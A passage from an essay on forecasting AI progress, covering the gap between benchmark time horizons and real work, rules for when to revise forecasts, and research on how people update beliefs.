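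The slope could still be biased if stronger people worked on the harder tasks. The recorded times would then be too short, mainly for long tasks, so the estimated horizons of recent models would be too low and progress would be faster than the chart shows. ErnestScribbler couldn't test this without more data from METR.

### Naam's case that benchmarks overstate real work

A measure can keep working and still not track what the forecaster cares about. The writer Ramez Naam made this case in November in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, using data from inside two AI companies. He found that AI models complete research tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI with 80% reliability. He had already raised the OpenAI figure to allow for ambiguous requests, impossible tasks and faulty tools.

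He compared these figures with METR-style horizons projected from capability scores, using a rule of thumb that five ECI points double the 80% horizon. The projected horizons were roughly nine hours for OpenAI, 33 times its own figure, and roughly six hours for Google, 41 times its own figure. He also found that OpenAI's internal horizon had grown far more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trend predicts. Google had published data for only one period, so its data can't confirm this.

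OpenAI's figures come from an AI classifier that judges whether agents succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them and how long a person would have needed. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, left out sessions with an uncertain outcome and reported that people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful 4–8 hour tasks. A November update with the same title gave success rates for March and October. The horizons in the table are rough estimates calculated from those rates by fitting METR's type of curve, with each group of tasks placed at its geometric midpoint.

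| | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| Success on 2–4 hour tasks | 23% | 46% |
| Success on 4–8 hour tasks | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The implied 50% horizon doubles about every five months, fairly close to METR's trend, but the 80% horizon barely changes. So the claim that real-world progress is much slower than benchmark progress depends heavily on the chosen reliability level. It is harder to dismiss how short the real-world horizons are, since even 2.2 hours is far below the benchmark figures for the same reliability.

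The 80% figures in this calculation are also fragile, because they lie well below the task lengths in the table. If October's 35% had been 36%, the implied 80% horizon would have been 13 minutes and would not have grown. Naam used more detailed data, so his estimate should be steadier.

Part of the gap in level was expected. METR times skilled people who are new to a project, and Naam acknowledges that an expert who knows the project well may be up to ten times as fast. A full tenfold difference would reduce his gaps from 33 and 41 to about 3 and 4. The benchmark figures in his comparison are also projections, because METR hadn't measured these models at those lengths.

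A more serious doubt is whether the mix of tasks stayed the same. OpenAI warned that its staff may have changed what they delegate as the models improved, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), from the Russian news site ixbt.com. The success rate would understate progress if researchers delegated harder work each month, and overstate it if they delegated more of the work that agents already do well. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs and 72% of technical questions, but at only 25% of tasks that involved writing code for inference systems, which run finished models. Between January and August, OpenAI saw notable growth in the use of agents for monitoring and technical help. If monitoring rose from a quarter of tasks to three quarters, and inference code made up the rest, overall success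 would rise from 39% to 66% without any improvement in the models.

Other evidence supports Naam's claim about the level. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, including the two with the highest ECI scores. Witkin had argued in January, in *Against the METR graph*, that METR's tasks are too artificial to show much about automation. He could quote METR's own list of how its tasks differ from real work: they rarely involve other people or agents, limit resources, or penalize mistakes.

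Witkin goes too far in concluding that the benchmark is almost uninformative. A constant gap would only push back the forecast dates. If the gap stayed at a factor of 33, the delay would be about five doublings, or 20 months at four months per doubling. A growing gap would be much worse, because no fixed delay could correct for it. Naam believes the gap is growing, but his evidence covers one company for a few months at one level of reliability. For now, his data are a good reason to forecast benchmark horizons and research automation separately, but only weak evidence for lowering the expected growth rate of either.

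### Checks before a release counts as a trigger

A forecaster who has decided that a certain score will start a new forecast should check the following before she acts on it.

1. Find out how many tasks lie near the new score. If two or three different outcomes would remove the surprise, wait for more data. If the score is a lower bound, use the probability of everything above it.
2. Recompute the result with cheating counted as failure, and look up how often the model cheated compared with its predecessors.
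3. Confirm that the harness, the budget and the number of attempts match those behind the earlier scores. If they don't, look for an older model tested under the new conditions.
4. Check the version of the tasks, the answer key and the analysis. If any of them has changed, re-baseline the old forecast first.
5. Make sure that both figures describe the same kind of sample, for example only released models.
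6. Compare the tasks with the thing the forecast is about. A record on automatically checked coding tasks can trigger a new forecast of such records, but a forecast of research automation needs some evidence from research work.

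## Setting triggers and schedules for revision

A release that passes these checks can trigger a new forecast. A team could instead ignore releases and revise on the first day of every quarter, which is easier to organise and leaves less to argue about. Control engineers have compared the two approaches exactly, because they face the same choice with satellites. A satellite can fire its thrusters to correct its course at fixed times, or only once it has drifted far enough off course.

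### The error of a stale forecast

Let x be the gap between the forecast a team has published and the one it would give today. If the team could predict which way its opinion would move, it should have changed its opinion already, so changes in x should be unpredictable. The simplest model with this property is a random walk that starts from zero after each revision and whose variance grows by 1 per unit of time.

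Under calendar revision, the expected squared gap is t when t units of time have passed since the last revision. If the team revises every h units, the mean squared error is

$$\frac{1}{h}\int_0^h t\,dt = \frac{h}{2}$$

Under a threshold rule, the team revises as soon as the gap reaches a in either direction. On average, x² grows at a rate of 1 and x⁴ at a rate of 6x². At the moment of revision x² equals a², so the average time between revisions must be a². At the same moment x⁴ equals a⁴, so the squared gap added up since the last revision must average a⁴/6. Dividing by the average time gives the mean squared error:

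$$\frac{a^4/6}{a^2} = \frac{a^2}{6}$$

Setting h = a² gives both rules the same number of revisions. The calendar then has an error of h/2 and the threshold rule h/6, one third as much. *Comparison of Periodic and Event Based Sampling for First-Order Stochastic Systems* (Åström and Bernhardsson, 1999) makes this comparison for machines. Its headline ratio is 4.7, partly because the two schemes correct the error differently. If both reset the error to zero, as a new forecast does, the ratio is 3.

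Suppose a team's median date for some milestone moves with a standard deviation of six months per quarter. This is a reasonable assumption, since Kokotajlo's median for Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in the first quarter of 2026, according to the AI Futures Project. If the team revises its published date every quarter, the typical gap between that date and its current median is 4.2 months. If it instead revises whenever the gap reaches six months, it still revises once a quarter on average, but the typical gap is only 2.4 months. On the quarterly schedule, the team makes many revisions when little has changed, and about a third of the time the gap grows past six months before the next revision.

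The same argument works for any reasonable rule. If κ is the kurtosis of the gap at the moment of revision, that is, E[x⁴]/E[x²]², then

$$\text{mean squared error} = \frac{\kappa}{6} \times \text{average time between revisions}$$

The kurtosis is 3 for a normal distribution, which gives the calendar's h/2. Its minimum is 1, which it reaches when the gap always has the same size at revision, as it does under the threshold rule. So no other rule can do better than the threshold at the same average rate of revision.

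The advantage depends on the gap being unpredictable. If the gap grew at a steady, known rate, both rules would trigger revisions at the same moments and perform equally well. A forecast that needs fresh inputs every year, such as company spending plans, goes stale partly at a predictable rate. *Optimal sampling and performance comparison of periodic and event based impulse control* (2012) found that event-based control also does better than periodic control for a class of systems more complicated than pure random walks.

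### Releases, noise and the cost of revising

A forecasting team can't watch the gap continuously, and it learns the most when a new model comes out. The table uses the kurtosis formula to show what happens if the team checks only at equally spaced releases. The threshold is in units of the gap's typical movement from one release to the next.

| Threshold | Average number of releases between revisions | Error, compared with a calendar at the same rate |
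|---|---|---|
| 0 (revise at every release) | 1 | 100% |
| 1 | 2.8 | 50% |
| 2 | 6.9 | 39% |
| 3 | 13 | 36% |

Most of the advantage remains as long as the team doesn't revise after every release. A minimum wait between revisions has a similar effect. Henningsson and Cervin (2006) studied that case in *Event-Based Control over Networks*. For a random walk, the best threshold rule had about 20% less error than correcting at every permitted opportunity, and its intervals between corrections were 62% longer. A fixed schedule with those longer intervals would have about twice the threshold rule's error.

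Henningsson and Cervin also point out that the right threshold grows with the volatility of whatever the system tracks. If AI progress became much more erratic than a team had assumed, the gap would exceed its original threshold at nearly every release, and the team would be back to revising on the release calendar. The team would hardly ever revise if progress became steadier.

Noisy measurement is a reason to apply the threshold to the change the team would make in its forecast, not to the miss. If a score is 4 points above the forecast and half of the expected variance in misses comes from measurement error, the best estimate of capability moves by only 2 points. Noise also leaves some error that no revision can remove. If this adds h/6 to the error of each rule, the calendar's error rises from h/2 to 2h/3 and the threshold rule's from h/6 to h/3, so the threshold rule's advantage falls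 from a factor of 3 to a factor of 2.

Revising costs effort and some of the readers' trust. Let c be the cost of one revision, expressed as an amount of squared error multiplied by time. The average cost of each rule per unit of time is then

$$\text{calendar: } \frac{h}{2} + \frac{c}{h} \qquad\qquad \text{threshold: } \frac{a^2}{6} + \frac{c}{a^2}$$

The best calendar interval is √(2c), and the best threshold a satisfies a⁴ = 6c. With these settings, the threshold rule's total loss is about 42% lower than the calendar rule's, and it triggers revisions less often by a factor of √3.

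To estimate c, a team can ask how long it would tolerate a wrong date before redoing the work. If it would tolerate being six months off for three months, c is 6² × 3 = 108. If the team's opinion moves by six months per quarter, as before, its variance grows by σ² = 12 per month, and the condition becomes a⁴ = 6cσ². The best threshold is then about nine months, which leads to a revision every seven months on average. The best calendar schedule would be a revision every four months. The estimate of c can be rough, because multiplying c by sixteen would only double the threshold.

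Sun, Polyanskiy and Uysal-Biyikoglu (2017), in *Remote Estimation of the Wiener Process over a Channel with Random Delay*, studied a sensor whose reports take a random time to arrive. The best rule is still to sample when the gap between the quantity and its estimate reaches a threshold, which depends on how far the quantity moves during the delay. A longer treatment, *Sampling of the Wiener Process for Remote Estimation over a Channel* (2017), proves that the sensor shouldn't take a new sample while the last one is on its way, and that it does better to wait a while even after the last one arrives. For a forecasting team, this suggests finishing one revision and letting the gap grow again before starting the next.

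Sun and colleagues also found that when the sampling times don't depend on the quantity being sampled, the problem reduces to keeping the information fresh. Revising a forecast on a calendar similarly limits how old the forecast gets, which is only loosely related to how wrong it is.

### Kinds of trigger

Measuring the gap directly would take much of the work of making a new forecast, so in practice forecasters rely on triggers that are easier to check.

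The easiest trigger is a named release, such as "we'll revise when GPT-6 comes out". Everyone can see whether it has happened, but the company decides which model gets the name. A team that waited for GPT-6 would have left its forecast unchanged for thirteen months, even though most of the progress in that time had already come with another company's model, Claude Fable 5.

A trigger based on the tail probability depends on a model's result instead of its name. A team might revise whenever its forecast gave less than a 4% chance of a score at least as extreme as the one observed. But forecasters with wider ranges then have to revise less often, and someone with very wide ranges never will. The trigger also ignores small misses that add up. Five independent results in a row, each with a tail probability of 20%, wouldn't set it off, although the chance of such a run is about 1 in 3,000. The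 running product of Bayes factors and the CUSUM both take accumulated misses into account.

Some teams will prefer a trigger that needs no statistics, such as a model reaching a forecast score early. If the forecast says 170 by the end of next year and a model scores 170 this spring, the team has to revise the forecast. But by then the forecast has usually been out of date for some time. This trigger also reacts only to fast progress. In the random-walk model, a team that revised only when its opinion had moved by a in one direction would eventually revise, but the average wait would be infinite. The published forecast would only ever move towards faster progress and would never move back, however slow progress became.

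Slow progress is easy to overlook because it produces no announcement, so a team needs to write down what would count as slow. If it expects the record ECI score to rise 15 points a year and the record is on trend today, about three months without a new record would leave it 4 points below trend.

Evidence other than a release is the hardest to specify in advance. It includes controlled studies of programmers, data from inside AI companies, and estimates like the one from METR that led to the November revision. A team that promises only to respond to "important new evidence" will probably judge evidence important when it supports what the team already suspects. The team would do better to name the sources and the quantity, for example any estimate by METR or Epoch AI of how much AI speeds up AI research, and to check the forecast whenever a new estimate appears, whichever way it points.

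The last kind of trigger is the failure of an assumption behind the forecast. It is probably the most valuable kind because it can prompt a revision before the forecast gets a date wrong, but it is hard to notice when an assumption has failed.

### Signposts

Military planners have a method for noticing. RAND, an American research institute, developed it while helping the US Army plan up to thirty years ahead. The Army had originally extrapolated current trends into a single likely future, an approach that looked much less sensible after the Soviet bloc collapsed. Dewar, Builder and colleagues (1993), in *Assumption-Based Planning*, describe five steps:

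1. List the important assumptions behind the plan, meaning those whose failure would change it significantly.
2. Work out which of them could fail within the planning period, and how.
3. Define signposts. A signpost is an event or threshold that clearly indicates that an assumption is becoming more or less vulnerable.
4. Define actions that would make the assumption more likely to hold, or to fail if that is preferable.
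5. Define actions that would prepare the organisation for its failure.

A forecaster mainly needs the first three. In his later book, also called *Assumption-Based Planning*, Dewar calls the important assumptions "load-bearing" and says the unstated ones are the hardest to find. He mentions a manufacturing company whose plans in late 2000 appeared to assume that the economic boom would continue. Its head of planning was surprised to hear this but agreed to consider a downturn, and the market turned before the company had finished.

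A signpost has to be genuine and unambiguous, and Dewar and colleagues expected ambiguity to cause more trouble. In one of the Army's scenarios, the United Nations replaced the United States as the world's policeman. One UN intervention wouldn't establish that change, nor would the UN leading three out of four interventions. Someone has to judge when the balance is clear between UN interventions, which count as corroborating instances, and American ones, which count as countervailing instances.

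"Coding uplift passes 2x" would be an ambiguous signpost for the same reason. In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues were weighing a METR study that found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, which METR thought was biased downwards, against an internal Anthropic survey that averaged 4. Uplift was either well below 2x or well above it, depending on the source. A usable signpost would name the study, the population and the number. Studies by people with no stake in the answer are preferable, since a company's staff may honestly overestimate how much its product helps them.

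The best-known success is from Royal Dutch Shell, and Dewar and colleagues take it from a book by the planner Peter Schwartz. In the 1980s Shell was considering a very expensive platform in the Troll gas field. The investment depended on gas prices holding up, which depended partly on an informal agreement that Europe would buy no more than 35% of its oil and gas from the Soviet Union. Shell's planners asked who might lead a Soviet opening to the West, and their list included Mikhail Gorbachev and the economist Abel Aganbegyan. In 1985 Gorbachev brought Aganbegyan to Moscow as his chief economic adviser.

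The story shows how specific a signpost can be, but it is weak evidence that the method works. People retell the signposts that came true, and the RAND report could only presume that Shell then acted on the warning. The report also acknowledges that a planning method's worth can't be proven in the short term. The case for using signposts in AI forecasting is therefore mainly that they take little effort. The AI 2027 predictions that Lifland and Kokotajlo graded already work somewhat like a set of signposts.

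Two practical suggestions from Dewar and colleagues also work well for AI forecasts. The first is to make someone responsible for watching each signpost, not necessarily the person who made the forecast. The second is to ask whether a warning would leave enough time to act. If a change of trend takes seven months to show in the data, and the user of a forecast needs a year to respond, no trigger will come early enough, so the user has to prepare for the faster trend before anyone detects it.

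### How forecasters revise now

Metaculus users can change their predictions at any time while a question is open, and the displayed median gives more weight to recent predictions. This comes close to the threshold rule with very little effort per revision, since moving a slider takes a few seconds. However, the median can move a long way without anyone recording why.

Betting markets also update continuously. Manifold's *Best METR 50% Time Horizon in 2026* offers separate bets on thresholds from 6 to 50 hours. Its rules allow a bet to pay out as soon as METR reports a horizon above the threshold, which gives the market a built-in trigger when a threshold is passed early. At one point traders gave a 71% chance of passing 16 hours and a 34% chance of passing 24.

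The AI Futures Project plans quarterly updates but does not follow that schedule strictly. Its revisions of 2 April, 16 August and 10 November 2026 were 136 and 86 days apart. METR's report prompted the November revision, but a strict three-month schedule would have required one six days later anyway. A fixed schedule would therefore have worked almost as well as the trigger in this case, though only because the report happened to appear near the end of the three-month interval.

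Revising on a fixed schedule also combines several pieces of evidence into one update. According to the AI Futures Project, the April revision took in METR's new task suite, results for Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, and a shorter estimate of the current doubling time. A single update saves work, but METR had published the Opus 4.6 result six weeks earlier, and readers in March had no way of knowing how much the group's opinion had changed.

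The International AI Safety Report, which more than thirty governments and international bodies support, comes out once a year. It summarises evidence rather than making forecasts, but it becomes outdated as forecasts do. *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, an article by Yoshua Bengio and two colleagues for the news site Transformer, gives the example of reasoning models. These were new and their implications uncertain when the January 2025 edition appeared, but within months millions of people were using them every day.

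The International AI Safety Report's *First key update* (2025), one of two shorter publications that followed the January edition, appeared on 15 October and covered only capabilities and their implications for risk. Forecasters could copy this approach, because a partial revision takes less work than a full one and so the threshold for starting it can be lower. The update still came almost nine months after the January edition, which is a long time in this field.

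### The survey wave of spring 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* describes a three-year panel of AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with an excellent record in forecasting competitions). Surveys go out monthly, but most cover different subjects, so any single forecast can go much longer than a month without a revision.

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the first wave to repeat a question, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, nine months after the question was first used. Respondents rated how large AI's impact would be by 2040 on a ten-point scale, on which electricity is an 8. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Asking the same people the same question is a strength because a change in the average can't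 come from a change in who answered.

Respondents in this wave also forecast the best 80% time horizon that any model would reach by the end of 2026. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR added Claude Mythos Preview at 3 hours and 6 minutes.

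About 84% of the increase the experts expected by December had happened after 18 days, or 7% of the forecast period. Their median forecast implied a doubling time of about seven months, METR's old long-run rate, when the AI Futures Project was already using four to four and a half months.

A trigger for values reached early would have caught the problem with the public's forecast but not with the other two, because the record of 3.1 hours was still below 3.4. Yet the experts' median was clearly out of date. The best horizon of the year can't fall when a weaker model comes out, so the median now implied an even chance that nobody would beat the record by more than about 10% in the remaining seven and a half months. Even at the old doubling time, the record would have reached about 6.5 hours by the end of December.

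Comparing the result with the value the forecast implied for that date works much better. If the experts expected steady exponential growth, they should have expected about 1.6 hours on 8 May. The measured value was almost twice that. Anyone who forecasts a value for December should therefore also write down what she expects before then. Otherwise she can't tell whether a result in May is ahead of her forecast.

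The same result undermined a longer-range forecast. The median expert gave a 50% chance that the 80% horizon would reach eight hours by 2030. Getting there from 3.1 hours takes 1.4 doublings, or less than a year even at a doubling time of seven months. A forecaster could still defend 2030, but she would have to say that she expects a sharp slowdown. Forecasters should attach each trigger to a quantity and, when it fires, review all the forecasts that depend on that quantity together.

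The published median may also mix forecasts made with different information, because people who answered on 10 May could have known about the new record, while those who answered in April could not. The Institute pointed out the METR result when it published the forecasts. If it had then waited nine months to ask again, as it did with the question about 2040, the year would have been over.

### A policy for a small team

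Suppose three people publish a median date for the automation of AI research, along with forecast paths for the ECI and METR's 80% horizon. They could adopt the following policy.

| Part | Rule |
|---|---|
| Quick estimate | Within a week of each record-setting model, and of each report from a source on the team's list, one person spends an hour writing down the date she would now give |
| Gap trigger | Start a full revision if the quick estimate is nine months or more from the published median, in either direction |
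| Score trigger | Start one if the record is more than 4 ECI points, or more than 0.8 doublings of the 80% horizon, above or below the forecast path |
| Assumption trigger | If a signpost shows that an assumption has failed, revise every forecast that depends on it |
| Waiting period | Wait up to four weeks for an independent evaluation, and publish the quick estimate in the meantime, marked as provisional |
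| Fixed review | Make a quick estimate and check the list of assumptions every quarter; do a full revision if twelve months have passed since the last one |

The nine months come from the calculation above, and a team whose opinion moves less, or that finds revision easier, should choose a smaller number. Four ECI points is twice the 2-point standard error used in earlier sections. Under Naam's rule that five points double the 80% horizon, four points equal 0.8 doublings. With six record-setting models a year, the trigger would go off by chance every three to four years, because it counts misses in both directions.

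The waiting period needs a fixed end because the evaluation may never come. METR says in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that an evaluation typically takes at least one to two weeks and that it may skip some releases. It published a horizon for Claude Opus 4.6 in the month of the model's release, but didn't publish one for Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, until 3 February. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were on its list of recent models without a horizon. After four weeks, the team should revise the forecast with the evidence it has and widen its ranges. If another model comes out during the wait, the team should add it to the same revision and keep the original deadline.

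In the random-walk model with a nine-month threshold, a one-month wait raises the mean squared error by about 65%, even though revisions are more than seven months apart on average. The increase is this large because the wait always falls when the gap is largest. The team should therefore publish the provisional estimate immediately, even though it is rough.

The fixed review must be rare enough that it seldom comes before the gap trigger. With these numbers, a full revision every six months would come first in almost half of all cases, compared with about one in six at twelve months. The quarterly check takes little effort and is meant to catch slow progress and assumptions that have failed without anyone noticing.

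This policy would have worked fairly well in 2026. A team that shared the experts' forecast in April would have started a revision on 8 May, because the new horizon was 0.96 doublings above the path. It could have skipped the waiting period, since METR's figure was an independent evaluation. In September, GPT-6 Astra's result was well within 4 points of Epoch AI's central estimate, so a team using that forecast would have stopped at the quick estimate. In November, METR's report on Anthropic would have set off the assumption trigger for any team that had written down that AI was still speeding up research only slightly.

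Thresholds chosen after the fact will suit the year they were chosen for, so a team should also test them on its own older forecasts. The forecast made at GPT-5's release, that progress would return to 8 ECI points a year, is a partial check. GPT-5.5 Pro was about 6 points above that path in April, so the score trigger would have gone off by then, no later than the running product of Bayes factors did. If a team had forecast 15 points a year, none of the record-setting models from GPT-5 to Astra would have set off the score trigger.

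## Revising too often and revising too rarely

A team can follow a good revision policy and still change its forecast by too much or too little each time. It isn't fair to judge the size of a change by what happened afterwards, as critics usually do. A forecaster who went from 50% to 70% on good evidence made no mistake, even if the event never happened.

Defining excessive and insufficient revision without hindsight means using the forecasts alone. A forecaster revises too much if her changes tend to reverse, and too little if they tend to continue in the same direction. In both cases, someone who had seen only her past forecasts could predict her next change and forecast more accurately than she does by making it first.

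### Why the next revision should be unpredictable

Suppose a forecaster gives a milestone a 40% chance and knows that tomorrow's test result will move her to either 60% or 30%. The chance of moving to 60% must be one in three, because 0.6 × 1/3 + 0.3 × 2/3 = 0.4. If she thought it was two in three, her average forecast for tomorrow would be 50%, and she should say 50% today. Probability theorists call this match between today's forecast and the average of tomorrow's possible forecasts the martingale property. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) tests AI agents for this property by fitting a line to their changes in belief against their previous beliefs. A slope of zero is rational, a positive slope means entrenchment, and a negative slope means overreaction.

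The expected change in a forecast has to be zero, but a forecaster can still be nearly certain which way her next revision will go if the unlikely revision in the other direction is large enough. Suppose a milestone has a 50% chance of arriving within twelve months, with the same chance each month if it hasn't arrived yet. The chance that it arrives in the first month is 5.6%. If it doesn't, the probability that it arrives in the remaining eleven months drops to 47%. So she can be 94% sure that she will revise down by three points, and the small chance of a jump from 50% to 100% balances this exactly.

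Median dates don't have to follow the rule even on average. In the same example, the median is always twelve months away, so it moves a month later with every month that passes without the milestone. After allowing for the chance that the milestone arrives, the median still moves about nine days later per month on average, while the mean date on average stays the same.

A median can also move earlier when events go exactly as expected. In the earlier example of two exponential stages of development, the median for the total was 1.68 years. If the first stage then finishes in its median time of 0.69 years, the median for the total falls to 1.39 years, because the first stage can no longer finish very late. Repeated revisions in the same direction are therefore weaker evidence of bad forecasting when the forecast is a median than when it is a probability.

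### The movement test

Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, turned the martingale property into a test that needs no knowledge of the evidence a forecaster saw. For a yes-or-no question with probabilities π₀, π₁ and so on up to π_T, they define movement as the sum of the squared changes:

$$m = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} (\pi_{t+1}-\pi_t)^2$$

The uncertainty at any moment is π(1 − π), which is highest at 50% and zero at 0% and 100%. The reduction in uncertainty is

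$$r = \pi_0(1-\pi_0) - \pi_T(1-\pi_T)$$

For a rational forecaster, expected movement equals expected reduction. The proof takes one line of algebra. For a single step, movement minus reduction simplifies to

$$(2\pi_t - 1)(\pi_t - \pi_{t+1})$$

The first factor is known before the step, and the second averages zero by the martingale property, so the product averages zero too.

For example, the chance of getting two heads in two coin tosses starts at 25%. If the first toss is tails, the chance drops to 0%, and the movement is 0.0625. If the first toss is heads, the chance rises to 50% and then goes to 0% or 100%, and the total movement is 0.3125 either way. The two cases are equally likely, so the average movement is 0.1875, which equals the initial uncertainty, 0.25 × 0.75.

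Now take a forecaster who gives 50%, then 70%, 40% and 80%.

| Step | Movement | Reduction in uncertainty | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% to 70% | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0 |
| 70% to 40% | 0.09 | −0.03 | 0.12 |
| 40% to 80% | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Total | 0.29 | 0.09 | 0.20 |

She moved more than three times as much as her gain in certainty would justify, on average. The excess comes from the two steps in which she moved back towards 50%. A step that starts at 50% always has zero excess, even if the revision is a bad one.

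The opposite pattern is a series of steps in the same direction. Someone who goes from 50% to 90% in four steps of ten points has a movement of 0.04 and a reduction of 0.16. If she did this on many questions, her readers could learn to expect the next step.

A single path of forecasts proves very little, though. The forecaster in the table would have been rational if her evidence had favoured the milestone by 2.3 to 1, then counted against it by 3.5 to 1, then favoured it by 6 to 1, as news sometimes does. Augenblick and Rabin show that a rational forecaster who starts at 50% has at most a 5% chance of ever accumulating more than 2.69 of movement, and they believe from simulations that the true cutoff is about 1.31. Each further swing between 40% and 80% would add 0.16, so she would need seven more to pass even the lower figure.

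A single question isn't enough to show that a forecaster revises too little. In Augenblick and Rabin's example, a politician will win an election if he gets through the campaign without a gaffe. If he does, a rational observer's probability rises slightly each day, with almost no total movement. They recommend testing a forecaster's record by pooling questions until the total movement is at least 3. A question that starts at 50% should contribute 0.25 on average by the time it resolves, so this takes about a dozen such questions, and most AI forecasters have published forecasts on far fewer.

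A series of expected dates is even harder to judge. Augenblick and Rabin prove that any such series could be almost certain to occur for some rational forecaster, because whether a two-year jump is large depends on how wide the forecaster's range is. If the forecaster also publishes her variance, the test works again, because the expected squared movement of her mean date should equal the expected fall in her variance. Forecasters who want others to check their revisions should therefore publish full distributions, or the probability of reaching the milestone by each of a few fixed dates.

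### What forecasting tournaments show about small updates

Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to 3,408 volunteers who forecast 291 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. Their forecasts moved 20% more than their reduction in uncertainty justified. The tendency was a stable trait, with a correlation of 0.71 between frequent forecasters' excess movement in the first and second halves of a year.

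Some of the apparent overreaction could be random error in the probabilities people reported. If each reported probability differs from the person's real belief by a random error with variance σ², the errors add an average of 2σ² to the measured movement at each step. But to explain the whole 20%, the errors would need a standard deviation of about 13 points for beliefs near 50%, which Augenblick and Rabin find implausible. The tournament also paid people for taking part rather than for accuracy, which is a better reason for caution.

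*Small Steps to Accuracy* (2020), by Pavel Atanasov and colleagues, examines updates in the same series of tournaments, using more than 400,000 forecasts on almost 500 questions. The most accurate forecasters made frequent, small updates. Less skilled forecasters tended either to confirm their first judgment or to make rare, large revisions. This fits the 20% excess, since forecasters who move in small steps avoid most of the unnecessary swings.

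Atanasov and colleagues found that people who updated in small steps owed their advantage to better initial forecasts. Someone who starts close to the truth has little to correct. An AI forecaster therefore won't necessarily improve by making her updates smaller, and doing so won't help if she starts far from the truth.

Small steps are also wrong when a single piece of evidence is strong. If a report justifies going from 20% to 60%, and a forecaster moves ten points a month to look measured, her published forecast will be 30 points too low in the first month, then 20, then 10. Readers who have noticed the habit will be able to predict her next revisions. Tournament questions mostly concerned events within about a year, and news about them arrived in small amounts. Most news between AI releases arrives the same way, so frequent small updates probably work in those quiet periods too. They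 work poorly in a week when METR reports that progress at a leading company has doubled in speed.

### Massey and Wu's experiments on detecting change

Laboratory experiments on sudden change match the forecaster's problem more closely. In *Detecting Regime Shifts*, Massey and Wu (2005) gave people a simplified version of it. A computer draws coloured balls from an urn with more red balls than blue. Before any draw, the computer may switch permanently to an urn with the opposite mix. People see the balls one at a time and have to judge whether the switch has happened.

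The correct answer depends on the balls and on two features of the system. One is the chance q of a switch before each draw. The other is the diagnosticity d, which measures how strongly a blue ball favours the blue urn. If the urns contain 60% and 40% blue balls, d is 1.5. If they contain 90% and 10%, it is 9. After one blue ball, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{switched}) = \frac{qd}{qd + 1 - q}$$

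| | Weak signal (1.5 to 1) | Strong signal (9 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Change is rare (1%) | 1.5% | 8.3% |
| Change is common (10%) | 14% | 50% |

A single blue ball justifies a probability of 1.5% in one corner and 50% in the opposite corner. After three blue balls in a row, the probabilities are 7% and 99%.

Massey and Wu told their subjects both q and d and paid them for accuracy. In the first experiment, 40 people at the University of Chicago gave a probability after each of ten balls, in 18 rounds that covered twelve combinations of q and d. They underreacted to blue balls in eleven of the twelve combinations. With q at 20% and d at 9, a blue ball raised the typical estimate by 12 points when it should have raised it by 23. With q at 2% and d at 1.5, a blue ball raised the estimate by 2.2 points instead of 5.6.

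The shortfall was much larger in points where change was common and signals were strong, but slightly smaller as a share of the correct revision, so these averages alone wouldn't establish much. The fitted model is more convincing. It implies that people behaved as though a 2% chance of a switch were about 3.4% and a 20% chance were about 10%. They treated a signal of 1.5 to 1 as about 2 to 1, and one of 9 to 1 as about 5.6 to 1.

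Massey and Wu's second experiment tested whether random errors could explain this pattern, since someone whose correct answer is near 100% can only err downwards. They chose sequences for which the correct final answer was always close to 40%, 50% or 60%, whatever the system. The pattern remained, and 29 of the 32 subjects mostly followed it.

In the third experiment, 50 students predicted the colour of the next ball. They should have switched to predicting blue when the blue urn became more likely than not. On average, they switched when the blue urn's probability was only 11% in the most stable and noisy setting, but waited until it was 90% in the most unstable and precise setting. Overall, they changed their predictions 42% more often than they should have, although people in the first experiment had mostly underreacted. Massey and Wu suggest that a yes-or-no choice encourages people to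 react to noise, whereas people who state a probability stay too close to their last estimate. If that holds for AI forecasters, those who ask "has the trend changed?" after each release will tend to react more than those who adjust a percentage.

Massey and Wu's explanation, the system-neglect hypothesis, is that people focus mostly on the signal and too little on the system that produced it. People therefore react similarly across systems, which means they react relatively too much when change is rare and signals are weak, and relatively too little when change is common and signals are strong.

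Two decades later, Wang, Wu and Wu found system neglect again in 30 people who did a similar task in a brain scanner (*Regime shift detection and neurocomputational substrates for under and overreactions to change*). Two control experiments with 30 people each ruled out explanations such as the effort of entering numbers. The samples are small, and this isn't an independent replication because George Wu is an author of both papers.

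### Which setting AI releases resemble

There is a good argument that AI releases belong in the stable, noisy corner, where people overreact. In the earlier example, where the ECI trend speeds up from 8 to 15 points a year, the first release after the change has a Bayes factor of only about 1.2, weaker than the weakest signal in the experiments. The trend also seldom changes, with only one clear break across the 18 record-setting models from GPT-4 to Claude Fable 5.

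One argument for revising more readily is that breaks in the trend are becoming more common. If METR's November estimate reflects a second break, the rate of breaks is closer to one in ten. Companies keep changing how they train models, and AI may now be speeding up the research itself. A forecaster who looks at several releases together, or at data from inside a company, also has much stronger evidence than a single benchmark score.

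Both arguments seem partly right, and together they suggest that change is fairly common but an individual release is a weak signal of it. In that case, the two errors that Massey and Wu measured work against each other. With a 10% chance of change and a signal of 1.5 to 1, their estimates imply that people would put the probability that a change has occurred at 13.6% after one signal, when the correct answer is 14.3%. After three such signals they would say 56% instead of 48%, a modest overreaction. But after one signal of 9 to 1, they would say 30% instead of 50%.

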